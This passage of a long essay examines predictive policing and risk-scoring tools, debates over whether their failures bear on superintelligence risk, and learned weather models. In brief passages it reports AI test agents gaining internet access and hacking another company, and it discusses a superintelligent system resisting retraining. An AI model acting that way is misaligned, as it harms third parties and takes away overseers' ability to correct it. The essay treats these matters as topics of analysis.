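In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) applied PredPol's published algorithm to drug crime in Oakland, California. Police records placed most of it in a few neighbourhoods, while estimates from public health data suggested that drug use was much more widespread. The algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. In a further simulation, police found additional crime wherever the algorithm sent them, which led the algorithm to target the same places even more strongly. HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, from the human rights research group where Lum worked, adds that this second result does not depend on the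 drug use estimates being right.

PredPol responded to such criticism by saying that its algorithm contains no data on race. That is true, but where people live often reveals much about their race. The Markup (2021) notes a better objection, that Lum and Isaac did not study any predictions PredPol had given to police. The Markup analysed such predictions for 38 US jurisdictions and found that the software disproportionately sent officers to low-income, Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

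Ensign and colleagues show mathematically how police records can drift away from the actual amount of crime. Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime but, by chance, police records contain 6 incidents in district A and 4 in district B. Each day a single officer visits one district, chosen at random in proportion to the records, and has a 50 percent chance of finding a crime there. The officer adds any crime to that district's record. The other district's record stays the same because nobody is there to look.

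After 100 days the officer will have found about 50 crimes, on average 30 in A and 20 in B. The records now show 36 incidents in A and 24 in B, so the gap between two identical districts has grown from 2 to 12. The software would still estimate that A has 60 percent of the crime, and more data of the same kind would not correct the estimate. Individual runs vary because early chance differences reinforce themselves, and in about two-thirds of runs A's share eventually settles between 45 and 75 percent. If the officer always visits the district with the longer record, the result is more extreme, and after 100 days A has about 56 recorded incidents while B still has 4.

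The model can also turn a small real difference in crime into a large difference in patrols. If an officer has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in one district and 11 percent in the other, the random version of the model eventually sends every patrol to the second. Ensign and colleagues also ran it with figures from two Oakland districts. The estimated crime rates would have justified sending 56.7 percent of patrols to the district with more crime, but the model eventually sent all of them there.

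Residents' reports weaken the loop because they arrive whether or not an officer is present. In the Oakland simulation, giving them the same weight as police discoveries brought the patrols closer to the correct shares but did not fully correct them. The paper therefore proposes discarding some police discoveries before training. If patrols go to A 90 percent of the time, the software ignores 90 percent of the crimes officers find in A and 10 percent of those they find in B. This repair worked in the simulations, but it assumes that police find crimes, and residents report them, at rates that match the true amount of crime. According to the paper, reporting varies by area and type of crime, which might make the repair fail.

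How much the feedback loop matters also depends on the crime. Police discover most drug offences themselves, whereas burglary victims usually call the police. The Los Angeles trial covered only burglary and vehicle crime, so Lum and Isaac's result for drugs doesn't show that the same loop affected the trial's forecasts.

### Scores for people

In late 2013 a Chicago police commander made an unannounced visit to Robert McDaniel, a 22-year-old man with no violent criminal record, and warned him not to commit any further crimes. McDaniel had not known he was on the Strategic Subject List. RAND later evaluated an early version of the list with 426 names. People on it were no more or less likely than a comparison group to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but police were more likely to arrest them for a shooting, possibly because officers used the list to look for suspects. If so, the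 list helped produce arrests that would seem to confirm its predictions.

Avon and Somerset Police, which covers Bristol and the surrounding area in south-west England, built a much larger collection of scores. Wilding and Burgess counted at least 23 models in their June 2026 investigation for Liberty Investigates and WIRED, *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn't be trusted*. The models covered risks such as committing burglary, missing a court date, going missing and suffering domestic abuse. The force's Offender Management App was designed to hold data on around 300,000 people. The Bristol Cable (2020) reported that the app scored known offenders from 1 to 100 using a range of data, including their criminal history, with more weight given to violent crime.

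The journalists obtained more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 of the models, covering 2017 to 2024, and gave them to Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms. Eticas found that most of the models had low precision, which is the share of flagged people who were flagged correctly. The precision of a burglary model stayed below 10 percent for more than three years. The force says it never deployed that model and that an automated process kept testing it. Eticas also criticised sharp changes in the scores and the lack of proper tests for discrimination. The force had compared the average risk scores of white people and people of colour, but this doesn't show whether the model makes more mistakes about one group.

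A single measure of a model's performance can be misleading. Avon and Somerset Police's *Predictive Data Science Models*, a 2025 reply to a public records request, gives the force's model for reoffending an accuracy of 99.2 percent, a precision (the share of flagged people who reoffended) of 75.5 percent, and a recall (the share of reoffenders who were flagged) of 33.9 percent. If these figures describe the same cases, about 98 people in every 10,000 reoffended, so a program that never flagged anyone would have been 99.0 percent accurate. Of those 10,000 people, the model flagged about 44, 33 of them correctly, and missed 65 reoffenders.

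Even these figures may be unreliable. The force also reports a Matthews correlation, a summary score that can never exceed the square root of precision times recall. For this model the limit is 0.51, but the published value is 0.71, so either one of the figures is wrong or they come from different sets of cases. Another model, for violent reoffending by adults, has a reported precision of 98.5 percent and recall of 99.6 percent. Nobody can predict violence that well, so the test was probably faulty. For example, information about the outcome may have leaked into the inputs.

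Two other models estimated children's risk of sexual and criminal exploitation. The Bristol Cable's *Bristol data tools risked wrongly flagging victims and suspects* (2026) reports that the first used data on about 1,000 children known to have suffered abuse, and raised a child's score for factors like repeated absence from school. Social workers at first found that they already knew most of what the scores showed. The police then wanted to cover five council areas instead of one, but they could not agree on data sharing with the other councils, so they rebuilt the models with police data alone. Staff soon noticed that recent victims of sexual offences scored lower than burglars, and the council had stopped using both models by June 2023.

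Gary Davies, who led the project, says that the scores did little harm because staff never relied on them. His claim is hard to check because reviewers could not find the source code or the list of variables, and neither the council nor the police appears to have kept a record of why they dropped the models.

### Legal limits and new programmes

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited using AI to assess or predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, the risk that a person will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. The ban concerns individuals, so it generally does not cover crime maps like PredPol's.

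The word "solely" is also open to argument because a police force can say that a score is only one part of an officer's judgement. Avon and Somerset Police, which is outside the EU, already describes its own system this way. The force's *Data science* states that an officer makes every final decision and that none of the models assesses how likely an individual is to commit a crime. But the force's 2025 list of models describes one as "Risk of reoffending", and it is difficult to see what such a score means if it does not measure likelihood.

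Britain has no equivalent ban. Amnesty International called for one in February 2025 (Dodd, 2025, *Predictive policing is racist and should be banned, says Amnesty*), and the campaign group Liberty wants a single law and a regulator for police technology. For now, oversight depends largely on the forces themselves. Avon and Somerset says on its website that a data science ethics group reviews each project, but a spokesperson told Wilding and Burgess that the group had never met, because no model had raised a potential ethical issue.

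The British government is expanding police use of AI through PoliceAI, a new body that will help bring AI tools to all 43 forces in England and Wales. Wilding and Burgess say it has £75 million in backing, while Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance Bristol Townhall* says the Home Office announced £115 million in January 2026. The College of Policing hosts PoliceAI. The college's chief executive, Andy Marsh, was chief constable of Avon and Somerset while the force was building many of its models. He says the college is examining around 100 AI tools already in use, including some for predictive policing.

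Person-based prediction also continues in the United States. According to 404 Media reporting described on Techdirt's *predictive policing* page in September 2026, the US Border Patrol's predictive units analyse people's financial activity and pass names to local police, who stop drivers who are not suspected of a specific crime.

### Whether these systems lead to general intelligence

None of these systems can account for anything outside its inputs. If a town installs street lights or closes a nightclub, the aftershock model's forecast stays the same until the crime records change. The model cannot identify why a street attracts burglars or what besides a patrol might help. The Markup describes another method, risk terrain modeling, which combines crime records with information about land use. In Newark, New Jersey, this method showed that many aggravated assaults happened in vacant lots,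 and community groups turned some city-owned lots into well-lit green spaces. But people still had to choose the land-use data and come up with the idea of green spaces.

Police are now starting to use general-purpose AI, mostly for jobs other than prediction. In 2026 Avon and Somerset Police listed Microsoft's Copilot Chat, a general assistant built on a language model, among the AI products it had used. Mint's *Why Britain’s police forces are taking to AI* describes Scottish police developing software to transcribe evidence, plan shifts and match reported thefts with advertisements on resale websites. Avon and Somerset's next tool is another narrow system, live facial recognition, which it plans to use for the first time in Bath on 25 November 2026.

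In these examples, general models work alongside crime forecasts and risk scores, and there is no sign yet that they are replacing them. PredPol declined for other reasons. The company, which had renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, announced it would close at the end of 2023. SoundThinking, a police technology firm, hired Geolitica's engineers but said it had not bought the code for predicting crime.

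Language models would be a more natural replacement for three of Avon and Somerset's models, which search reports for listed words to find crimes that officers have wrongly filed as non-crimes. One of the three finds only 14 percent of the misfiled crimes it should. A language model can interpret a whole report, including wording that isn't on a list, though it would also need testing on real reports.

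Extending predictive policing systems is not a pathway to general intelligence. With more cells and more records, the aftershock model would produce a larger or more detailed crime map, but no amount of burglary data would enable it to read a witness statement. Avon and Somerset's experience supports the same conclusion. The force says it has deployed 40 to 50 models since 2013, mainly decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, and regressions, which add up weighted inputs. It still used separate models in 2025 for violent reoffending by children and by adults. When the exploitation models lost some of their inputs, they performed worse at their single task.

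The methods used in predictive policing make only a slightly better case for a pathway to general intelligence. Training the aftershock model means finding the parameter values that make past crimes most probable, and language models learn from text on the same principle. But statisticians used that principle long before PredPol existed, and the policing model took its form from earthquake research. Predictive policing's clearest contribution to AI is a warning about feedback loops, which Ensign and colleagues also expect in software for hiring, lending and parole. There is a separate dispute over whether such failures are relevant to superintelligence.

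A crime forecaster could more plausibly become a component of a general AI system. A system that helped a police chief plan patrols might run the aftershock model, compare its map with staff rotas and explain the resulting plan. The general system would do nearly all of the work that requires breadth, and it would be just as general without the forecaster, though it would have one less source of information.

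## Whether policing and other risk-scoring tools bear on Bostrom's concerns

Courts, lenders and hospitals also use predictive scores, and many of their tools have failed in ways similar to predictive policing. Writers on AI disagree about whether these failures are relevant to superintelligence. Some think they aren't, and that worrying about superintelligence distracts people from the failures. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, take the failures as evidence that society limits what AI can do, however capable it becomes. Others see them as small versions of the mistakes Bostrom feared, or argue that enough limited systems could cause a catastrophe without superintelligence.

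### The distraction argument

In *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, a 2016 New York Times essay, the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford complained that warnings from people like Elon Musk and Bostrom had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences. She called this "hand-wringing" a distraction from the real problems of existing AI. One of her examples was software that scores how likely defendants are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that it wrongly flagged black defendants as high-risk twice as often as white defendants. In *There is a blind spot in AI research*, published later that year, Crawford and Calo (2016) argued that fears about the future were distracting researchers too.

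Similar complaints have continued. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today, and *Big bang, low bar* responds to it. In September 2026, Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* objected that talk of "rogue" AI agents obscures many important issues.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Risk-scoring tools and similar systems already harm people.
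2. They would do so even if superintelligence were impossible.
3. Attention, money and political effort are limited, and concern about superintelligence takes some of them away from present harms.
4. Therefore, concern about superintelligence leaves people less protected from existing AI.

Few people dispute that existing tools do harm, or that this harm would exist without superintelligence. The argument therefore depends on whether concern about one danger reduces concern about the other.

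In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about existential risk makes the public less concerned about AI's immediate harms. In three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read headlines about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none. In two of the experiments, the existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The existential headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe.

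One contrary result came from the second experiment, in which people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the large number of tests, this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051), and no such drop appeared in the larger third experiment.

These experiments leave out much of what Crawford was complaining about. A participant can rate both kinds of risk as high, but a funder who spends a million dollars on one cannot spend it on the other. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the effects on funding, regulation and institutional agendas as open questions.

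The evidence on funding is mostly anecdotal. In Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half*, Robert Hart wrote in 2017 that critics had offered no evidence that interest in superintelligence distracts from the problems of contemporary AI. He suggested that it was also bringing money and attention to those problems, citing the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which started with $13 million largely because of the work of a sister centre known for studying the risks of advanced AI.

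In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked at four ways distraction might happen, such as company executives dominating policy debates or politicians writing laws mainly for future systems. They found little support for any of them. Their best example is California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models, partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised systems. But the vetoed bill took up time legislators could have spent on existing tools. One of the paper's authors also works at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a pause in AI development in 2023, so the paper comes partly from one side of the dispute.

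Experts do not appear preoccupied with any single danger. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three areas of AI risk that worried them most for the years 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, but only 26.8 percent chose them. Disinformation, a present harm, was close behind at 22.1 percent.

The distraction premise is therefore unproven, and the best evidence about public opinion goes against it. Even if it were true, the tools could still have a bearing on superintelligence. Research on road accidents may take money from research on plane crashes, but it can still show how fatigue leads to mistakes in both driving and flying.

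### Limits that greater intelligence might not remove

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) examines tools that use machine learning to predict something about a person's future and then base a decision about that person on the prediction. This includes COMPAS, a program that helps courts decide whether to release defendants before trial, but not PredPol, which sends police to places and makes no decisions about individuals. The researchers collected 47 possible examples from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and chose eight for close study. They found at least partial evidence of the same seven flaws in all eight.

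| Flaw | Example |
|---|---|
| Accurate predictions can lead to bad decisions | A student may be likely to drop out because she is moving to another city, so extra help at school would not keep her there |
| The target differs from what people care about | ImpactPro, a tool for choosing patients who need extra care, predicts their healthcare costs instead of their needs |
| New cases differ from the training data | Some US jurisdictions use a pretrial score although violent reoffending there is less than a tenth as common as in the training data |
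| People's lives are hard to predict | COMPAS has access to 137 facts about a defendant but does about as well as a formula that uses two |
| Errors fall more heavily on some groups | COMPAS wrongly flags black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants |
| People can't effectively challenge the result | A Dutch program wrongly accused 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, in many cases because of incorrect data |
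| People adapt their behaviour to the tool | A proposed score for allocating kidneys would have given patients a reason to take less care of their own |

Wang and colleagues argue that better engineering cannot easily remove these flaws, so developers should have to justify a tool before anyone uses it. Would a far more intelligent system have the same flaws?

The problem of unequal errors in risk scoring largely does bear on Bostrom's concerns, because it is arithmetical. Suppose a court labels defendants in two groups high-risk or low-risk, and in both groups 60 percent of high-risk defendants and 10 percent of low-risk defendants reoffend. In group A, 50 of 100 defendants reoffend, while in group B only 20 of 100 do. For the percentages to hold, the court must label 80 people high-risk in group A and 20 in group B. Of the 50 people in group A who don't reoffend, 32 are labeled high-risk,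 or 64 percent. In group B, 8 of the 80 who don't reoffend are labeled high-risk, or 10 percent.

The court could make these error rates equal, but the same label would then mean different things in the two groups. A more intelligent system could make fewer mistakes overall, but the conflict would disappear only if its predictions were perfect or both groups reoffended at the same rate.

Other flaws come partly from the systems' narrowness. Wang and colleagues describe an algorithm that learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk for hospital readmission. Patients with asthma did well because doctors often sent them to intensive care, where they received better treatment. A system with general medical knowledge might have recognised this explanation, as a doctor would. So not all seven flaws support the idea that the limits lie in society.

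Narayanan and Kapoor, who both worked on that paper, make a broader argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that AI changes society only when people turn it into products and organisations adopt them, and that adoption is slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences. They conclude from this that more capable AI will transform society over decades, which gives institutions time to adapt and people the chance to stay in control.

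Risk-scoring tools are part of their evidence for slow adoption. Most of the roughly 50 applications in the earlier paper use decades-old statistical methods, usually regression with a small set of hand-picked inputs. One reason is that complex models can fail in ways that are hard to notice beforehand. The healthcare software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool performed well in the company's own tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics to treat sepsis. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases.

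Narayanan and Kapoor also think that some social events involve so much chance that skilled people already predict them about as well as anyone could. Scott Alexander, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, replied that humans did not evolve to win forecasting contests, so there's no reason to think they have reached the limit. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they meant trained teams with computer tools, whose abilities can keep improving. This addresses the point about evolution, but it doesn't show that such teams are near the limit.

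They do not dismiss the danger Bostrom described. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI system acts disastrously against its developer's or user's intentions, a "speculative" risk. By this they mean that we don't yet know whether the true risk is zero, though research might tell us. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan called threats to human existence a valid concern and said he was glad people were researching them. Crawford was much less welcoming of such work in the essay.

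The weakest part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is the claim that the risks of AI arise during deployment and not during development. In 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained access to the internet and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. This harm did not depend on a hospital or court adopting the agents. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, written that September, Narayanan and Kapoor still use their framework but say that new evidence has changed their views on AI safety.

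Slow adoption by courts is also poor evidence about AI research, since a company can use a new model in its own laboratory as soon as the model works. In their 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an AI system that improved itself would not thereby overcome external obstacles such as regulation and slow-moving institutions. But they acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves repeatedly.

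### Shared causes of failure

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Baum (2016) responded to Crawford's essay by arguing that near-term and long-term dangers have enough in common for people to work on both at once. A drone programmed to kill terrorists might also kill civilians, and a superintelligence designed for the stock market might physically attack humans. In both cases, a machine does harm as a side effect of pursuing something else.

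One could argue that risk-scoring tools fail for reasons that would also apply to a superintelligent machine, so we can learn about the dangers of such a machine by studying these tools. This argument is more plausible for some causes of failure than for others.

Risk-scoring tools bear most clearly on Bostrom's concerns when they are built to predict the wrong thing. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but one lives near a good hospital and costs $6,000 a year to treat, while the other can rarely see a doctor and costs $2,000. A tool that predicted costs perfectly would put the first patient far ahead of the second for extra care. Greater accuracy wouldn't help, because the tool would still be predicting cost instead of illness. Bostrom's paperclip machine has the same problem, since making it more capable only makes it better at pursuing a badly chosen goal.

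The two cases differ once people notice the mistake. They can retrain ImpactPro to predict something else, and the tool has no goal that would give it a reason to resist. Bostrom's machine would have such a reason, as well as the general ability to find ways of resisting. The healthcare example therefore supports his premise that goals are hard to specify, but it isn't evidence for instrumental convergence.

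A second shared cause is that training often ignores the effects of a system's own output. Wang and colleagues point out that setting a higher bail because of a predicted risk can make a defendant more likely to reoffend, and a higher loan premium can make a borrower less likely to repay. For example, a borrower might have an 8 percent chance of default at the normal interest rate. If a model wrongly estimates 15 percent and the lender charges more, the higher payments could raise the real chance to 15 percent. Over many such borrowers, the lender's records would match the model's estimates, so an audit comparing the two would not reveal the original error.

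This problem could be worse in a more powerful system whose outputs affected more people. An agent could deliberately change the world to suit its goal, but the loan model doesn't choose its estimates for their consequences, and it affects borrowers only through a lender's decision. The loan example shows that a system's effects can go unnoticed when its accuracy figures are good, which would be useful to know about any AI, but it doesn't show that a system would try to hide them.

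People may also come to rely on a system so much that they can't easily withdraw it. Wang and colleagues imagine a US state that replaces the minimum driving age with a risk score. Families can no longer plan when to buy a car, and teenagers who pass start to drive less carefully because they think the score shows they are safe. Institutions that depend on a score might also lose the staff who could do the work without it.

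The real cases give less support to this worry. Epic stopped selling its standard sepsis tool after a study and news reports exposed its poor performance, Oregon withdrew a tool for deciding which families social workers should investigate, and Kent Police dropped PredPol. People can withdraw narrow tools fairly easily because each one does a single job, which somebody usually did before the tool was introduced. Replacing a general system that handled many connected jobs would probably be harder, but we can't tell from these examples how much harder.

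Even if the two dangers share some causes, they may need different remedies. Baum proposes three remedies for both: a stronger focus on benefits to society, more technical research on avoiding side effects, and closer links between AI experts and governments. None of these seems likely to make either danger worse. Narayanan and Kapoor, however, describe a case where remedies conflict. Making powerful AI widely available would prevent a few companies from controlling it, which they think would make society more resilient. But if superintelligence is a real danger, wide availability would make it harder to contain.

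### Catastrophe without superintelligence

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" existential risks from AI. As Narayanan and Kapoor describe her work, a decisive risk involves an open takeover, for example by an uncontrollable superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds gradually as AI creates serious vulnerabilities and erodes economic and political structures.

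One premise of the accumulative argument is that many limited systems can each weaken something society relies on, such as fair courts or trustworthy news. The others are that these kinds of damage can reinforce one another, and that a sufficiently weakened society might never recover from a war or pandemic it would otherwise have survived. If all three are true, AI could contribute to an existential catastrophe even if no single system were general or had goals of its own.

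*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) similarly argues that the political and social effects of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society has a 10 percent chance of a terrible pandemic this century and a 1 percent chance of never recovering if one happens. The chance of permanent collapse from this cause is then 0.1 percent. If AI damages public trust so badly that the chance of never recovering rises to 3 percent, the chance of permanent collapse triples to 0.3 percent, even though AI has not caused any pandemics.

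The most serious objection is that societies usually repair themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to bring large problems such as job losses, mass surveillance and democratic decline, but think these are unlikely to be existential. The Industrial Revolution caused terrible working conditions, and people responded with new political movements. For damage to become permanent, it would have to accumulate faster than people could repair it, or disable the institutions they use to repair it, including courts, elections and a free press.

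Whether risk scores could pose an existential risk also depends on what "existential" means. Swoboda and colleagues use the word mainly for human extinction, and it is hard to see how inaccurate risk scores could lead to that. They note that the philosopher Toby Ord also includes permanent collapse and dystopias from which humanity cannot recover. Risk scores could plausibly contribute to such a dystopia if a government used them to identify and detain potential opponents, who would otherwise try to reverse the damage. In that case, the government would be pursuing the goal, and its tools could remain narrow.

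The accumulative argument therefore describes a possible danger, but existing scoring tools give only weak evidence that it is likely. These tools have harmed many people, but critics have gotten several of them withdrawn. Even a strong case for accumulative risk would not make Bostrom's danger less likely. Swoboda and colleagues make this point about the related argument that reducing human recklessness and carelessness would be enough to prevent AI disasters. Preventing some dangers might require both better institutions and research on superintelligence.

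### Steps toward general intelligence and lessons about its risks

People often confuse two questions about a narrow tool: whether it is a step toward general intelligence, and whether we can learn from it about the risks of general intelligence. The answers can differ. Bostrom drew lessons from the trading programs in the flash crash, for example, even though they did little to bring general AI closer.

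A tool is a step toward general AI only if it contributes something important to a more general system. COMPAS contributes almost nothing, since a formula with two inputs can nearly match it. A tool can still offer a lesson if the cause of its failure would remain in a general system that could act by itself. Courts want to predict crime but have records only of arrests, so a far more intelligent system that learned to predict arrests would still have the wrong target.

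## Weather models and game-playing systems: superhuman skill in one domain

Weather models and game-playing programs are better evidence about where a very good narrow system might lead than crime forecasts and risk scores, which are often poor predictors. The best learned weather models now beat the physics simulations that forecasters relied on for decades, and the best game programs beat every human player. If great skill in one domain tends to spread to others, we should see it in these systems.

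### How a learned model steps the weather forward

Every global forecast starts from an analysis, an estimate of the state of the whole atmosphere at one moment that a weather centre builds from satellite, balloon and ground observations. In a conventional forecast, a supercomputer uses the equations of fluid motion and heat to calculate the atmosphere a short time later, and repeats this until it reaches the day in question. A learned model works in the same way but has a neural network in place of the equations:

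X(t + 1) = M(X(t), X(t − 1); θ)

Here X(t) is the state of the atmosphere at step t, M is the network and θ stands for its parameters. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind model in which each step covers six hours. The state consists of 84 numbers, such as temperature and wind at different heights, for every point on a grid, with points spaced about 28 kilometres apart. The grid has about a million points, so each state contains roughly 87 million numbers.

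Engineers train the model on past weather. It receives the weather at midnight and 6 a.m. on some day in, say, 1994 and predicts the weather at noon. To forecast 15 days ahead, the model uses its own prediction as the next input and repeats the step sixty times. Errors can build up, because a storm that is slightly out of place after one step starts the next step in the wrong place. Alet and colleagues reduce this problem by training the model on runs of up to three days as well as on single steps.

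Small errors in the starting state also grow, so weather centres run many slightly different forecasts, called an ensemble. A common score for an ensemble, the continuous ranked probability score, is the average distance between the forecasts and the actual value, minus half the average distance between the forecasts themselves. Suppose two forecasts give 18 and 22 degrees and the temperature turns out to be 20. The average error is 2 and half the average spread is 1 (counting each forecast's distance from itself as zero), so the score is 1. If both forecasts had given 22 degrees, the average error would still have been 2, but the score would have been 2, which is worse, because the ensemble would have shown no uncertainty.

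### Scores against physics-based forecasts

Google DeepMind's GraphCast, an early success, could forecast ten days of weather in under a minute. *GraphCast* (2022) reports that the model beat the most accurate conventional single forecasts on 90 percent of 1,380 targets, such as the temperature at a certain height three days ahead. GenCast followed a year later and produced ensembles of forecasts. *GenCast* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and Alet, 2023) reports that the model beat the leading physics-based ensemble on 97.4 percent of 1,320 targets.

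The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run its own learned model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), daily alongside its physics-based system since February 2025, and it added an ensemble version that July. *Forecast performance 2025*, by Haiden and Chevallier, reports that the learned forecasts are more accurate than the physics-based ones for most variables, with errors typically 5 to 15 percent lower several days ahead. They also predict the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately, but they underestimate the cyclones' strength.

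Google's models have improved further. WeatherNext Cyclones, described by Alet and colleagues, beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 99.2 percent of general weather targets. Five days ahead, it misplaced the centre of a cyclone by an average of 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for the ensemble. The ensemble matches that 230-kilometre error only about 3.75 days ahead, so Google's model gives about 30 hours more warning. When Hurricane Isaias approached the United States in October 2026, conventional models at first predicted it would head toward southeastern Louisiana. According to KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), Google's model predicted from the start that it would hit the western Florida Panhandle, where it came ashore.

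These models still depend on the physics-based systems they outperform. Most learned models train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF produced with a physics-based model, and AIFS starts each forecast from an analysis made with ECMWF's physics-based system. When ECMWF tested a 2026 upgrade of that system, the new analyses raised the first AIFS version's temperature errors by up to 20 percent. Clare, Hahner and colleagues explain in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that engineers had to correct this by training the next version on samples of the new analyses. AIFS is therefore narrow enough that a better description of the same atmosphere required retraining.

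Google is trying to reduce this dependence. Its *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) announced a version that also learns directly from weather stations and satellites and makes a new forecast every hour. The claims about its accuracy are recent and come mostly from Google.

### How far the skill transfers

Microsoft's Aurora is an ambitious attempt to make one weather model do several jobs. Its developers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter network on more than a million hours of atmospheric data, then trained it further for particular tasks. *A Foundation Model for the Earth System* (2024) reports that Aurora beat physics-based simulations on 74 percent of targets for air pollution and 86 percent for ocean waves. Waves and pollution follow different laws from wind and rain, so these results seem to be good evidence that the initial training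 transferred to new tasks.

The evidence is weaker than it looks, however. Beating a physics simulation shows that Aurora forecasts pollution well, but not how much its training on weather helped. Measuring that would require comparing it with a network of the same size trained on pollution alone. *Toward Mechanistic Interpretability of an AI Foundation Model Fine-Tuned for Atmospheric Chemistry* (2026) also reports that Aurora's first round of training already included data on atmospheric chemistry, not just weather. And for both tasks, Aurora needed people to choose the new variables, collect the data and run the additional training. ECMWF likewise had to add wave variables to AIFS before it could forecast waves. *Representing the Surface Ocean in ECMWF's data-driven forecasting system AIFS* (2026) reports that the resulting wave forecasts had errors about 10 percent lower than those of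 the physics-based wave model.

Google's cyclone model provides clearer evidence of transfer, though between more closely related tasks. Alet and colleagues trained it on about 20 terabytes of atmospheric data and about 10 megabytes of records of nearly 5,000 cyclones. Training on the two datasets together improved forecasts of both the atmosphere and cyclones. It also largely corrected the underestimation of storm strength, because the cyclone records contain peak wind speeds that the coarse atmospheric grid misses.

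A harder test is whether a model can forecast something more extreme than anything in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran this test on FourCastNet, a model that needs little enough compute to be trained many times. They removed from the training data every moment when the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Because stronger storms have lower pressure, this removed roughly all cyclones in Categories 3 to 5, and a quarter of the data overall. They then used the model to forecast 20 storms of Category 5, the strongest class, with pressures below 970 hectopascals.

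A version trained on all the data forecast strong tropical storms fairly well, although it made them somewhat too weak. When a version was trained without such storms, its forecasts of central pressure barely went below 980 hPa. If the forecast began when a storm was already stronger than any in its training data, it predicted that the storm would weaken. The smaller amount of data did not cause the failure, because removing a random quarter that contained no strong storms did no harm. All the versions scored about the same on ordinary weather, so the usual average scores would not have revealed the problem. An emergency planner relying on the restricted model would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm without any sign that the forecast was wrong.

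The restricted model was still trained on many storms with very low pressure outside the tropics, but these didn't help, apparently because they work differently. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, while storms farther from the equator depend on contrasts between warm and cold air. Sun and colleagues also trained versions that lacked strong storms in only one ocean, and these did much better. The version without strong western Pacific storms, for example, forecast 3 of 13 such storms about as well as the fully trained model. FourCastNet could therefore apply what it had learned in one ocean to another, but could not generalize from weak storms to strong ones or from one type of storm to another.

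Some of the same researchers found a similar pattern in newer models. In April 2024 a storm over Dubai brought 60 millimetres of rain in 12 hours, averaged over the surrounding area. The highest value for that area in the training data was 33 millimetres, yet GraphCast and AIFS both predicted more than 50 five days ahead. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) concluded that the models had probably learned from comparable or heavier storms of the same type, many of which appeared elsewhere in the training data. It found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker rain in Dubai. Retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch, as in the cyclone experiment, would have been too expensive, so this conclusion is less certain.

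Recent results on heat are more favourable to learned models. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that AI ensembles beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record heat in every region they considered. They argue that earlier studies reached the opposite result because they compared single forecasts designed to predict different quantities. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the cyclone experiment. Researchers usually define records locally. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026), for example, uses a separate record for each grid point and month. A temperature that breaks the April record in Paris may be ordinary in Seville, so a model can predict it without exceeding the temperatures in its training data.

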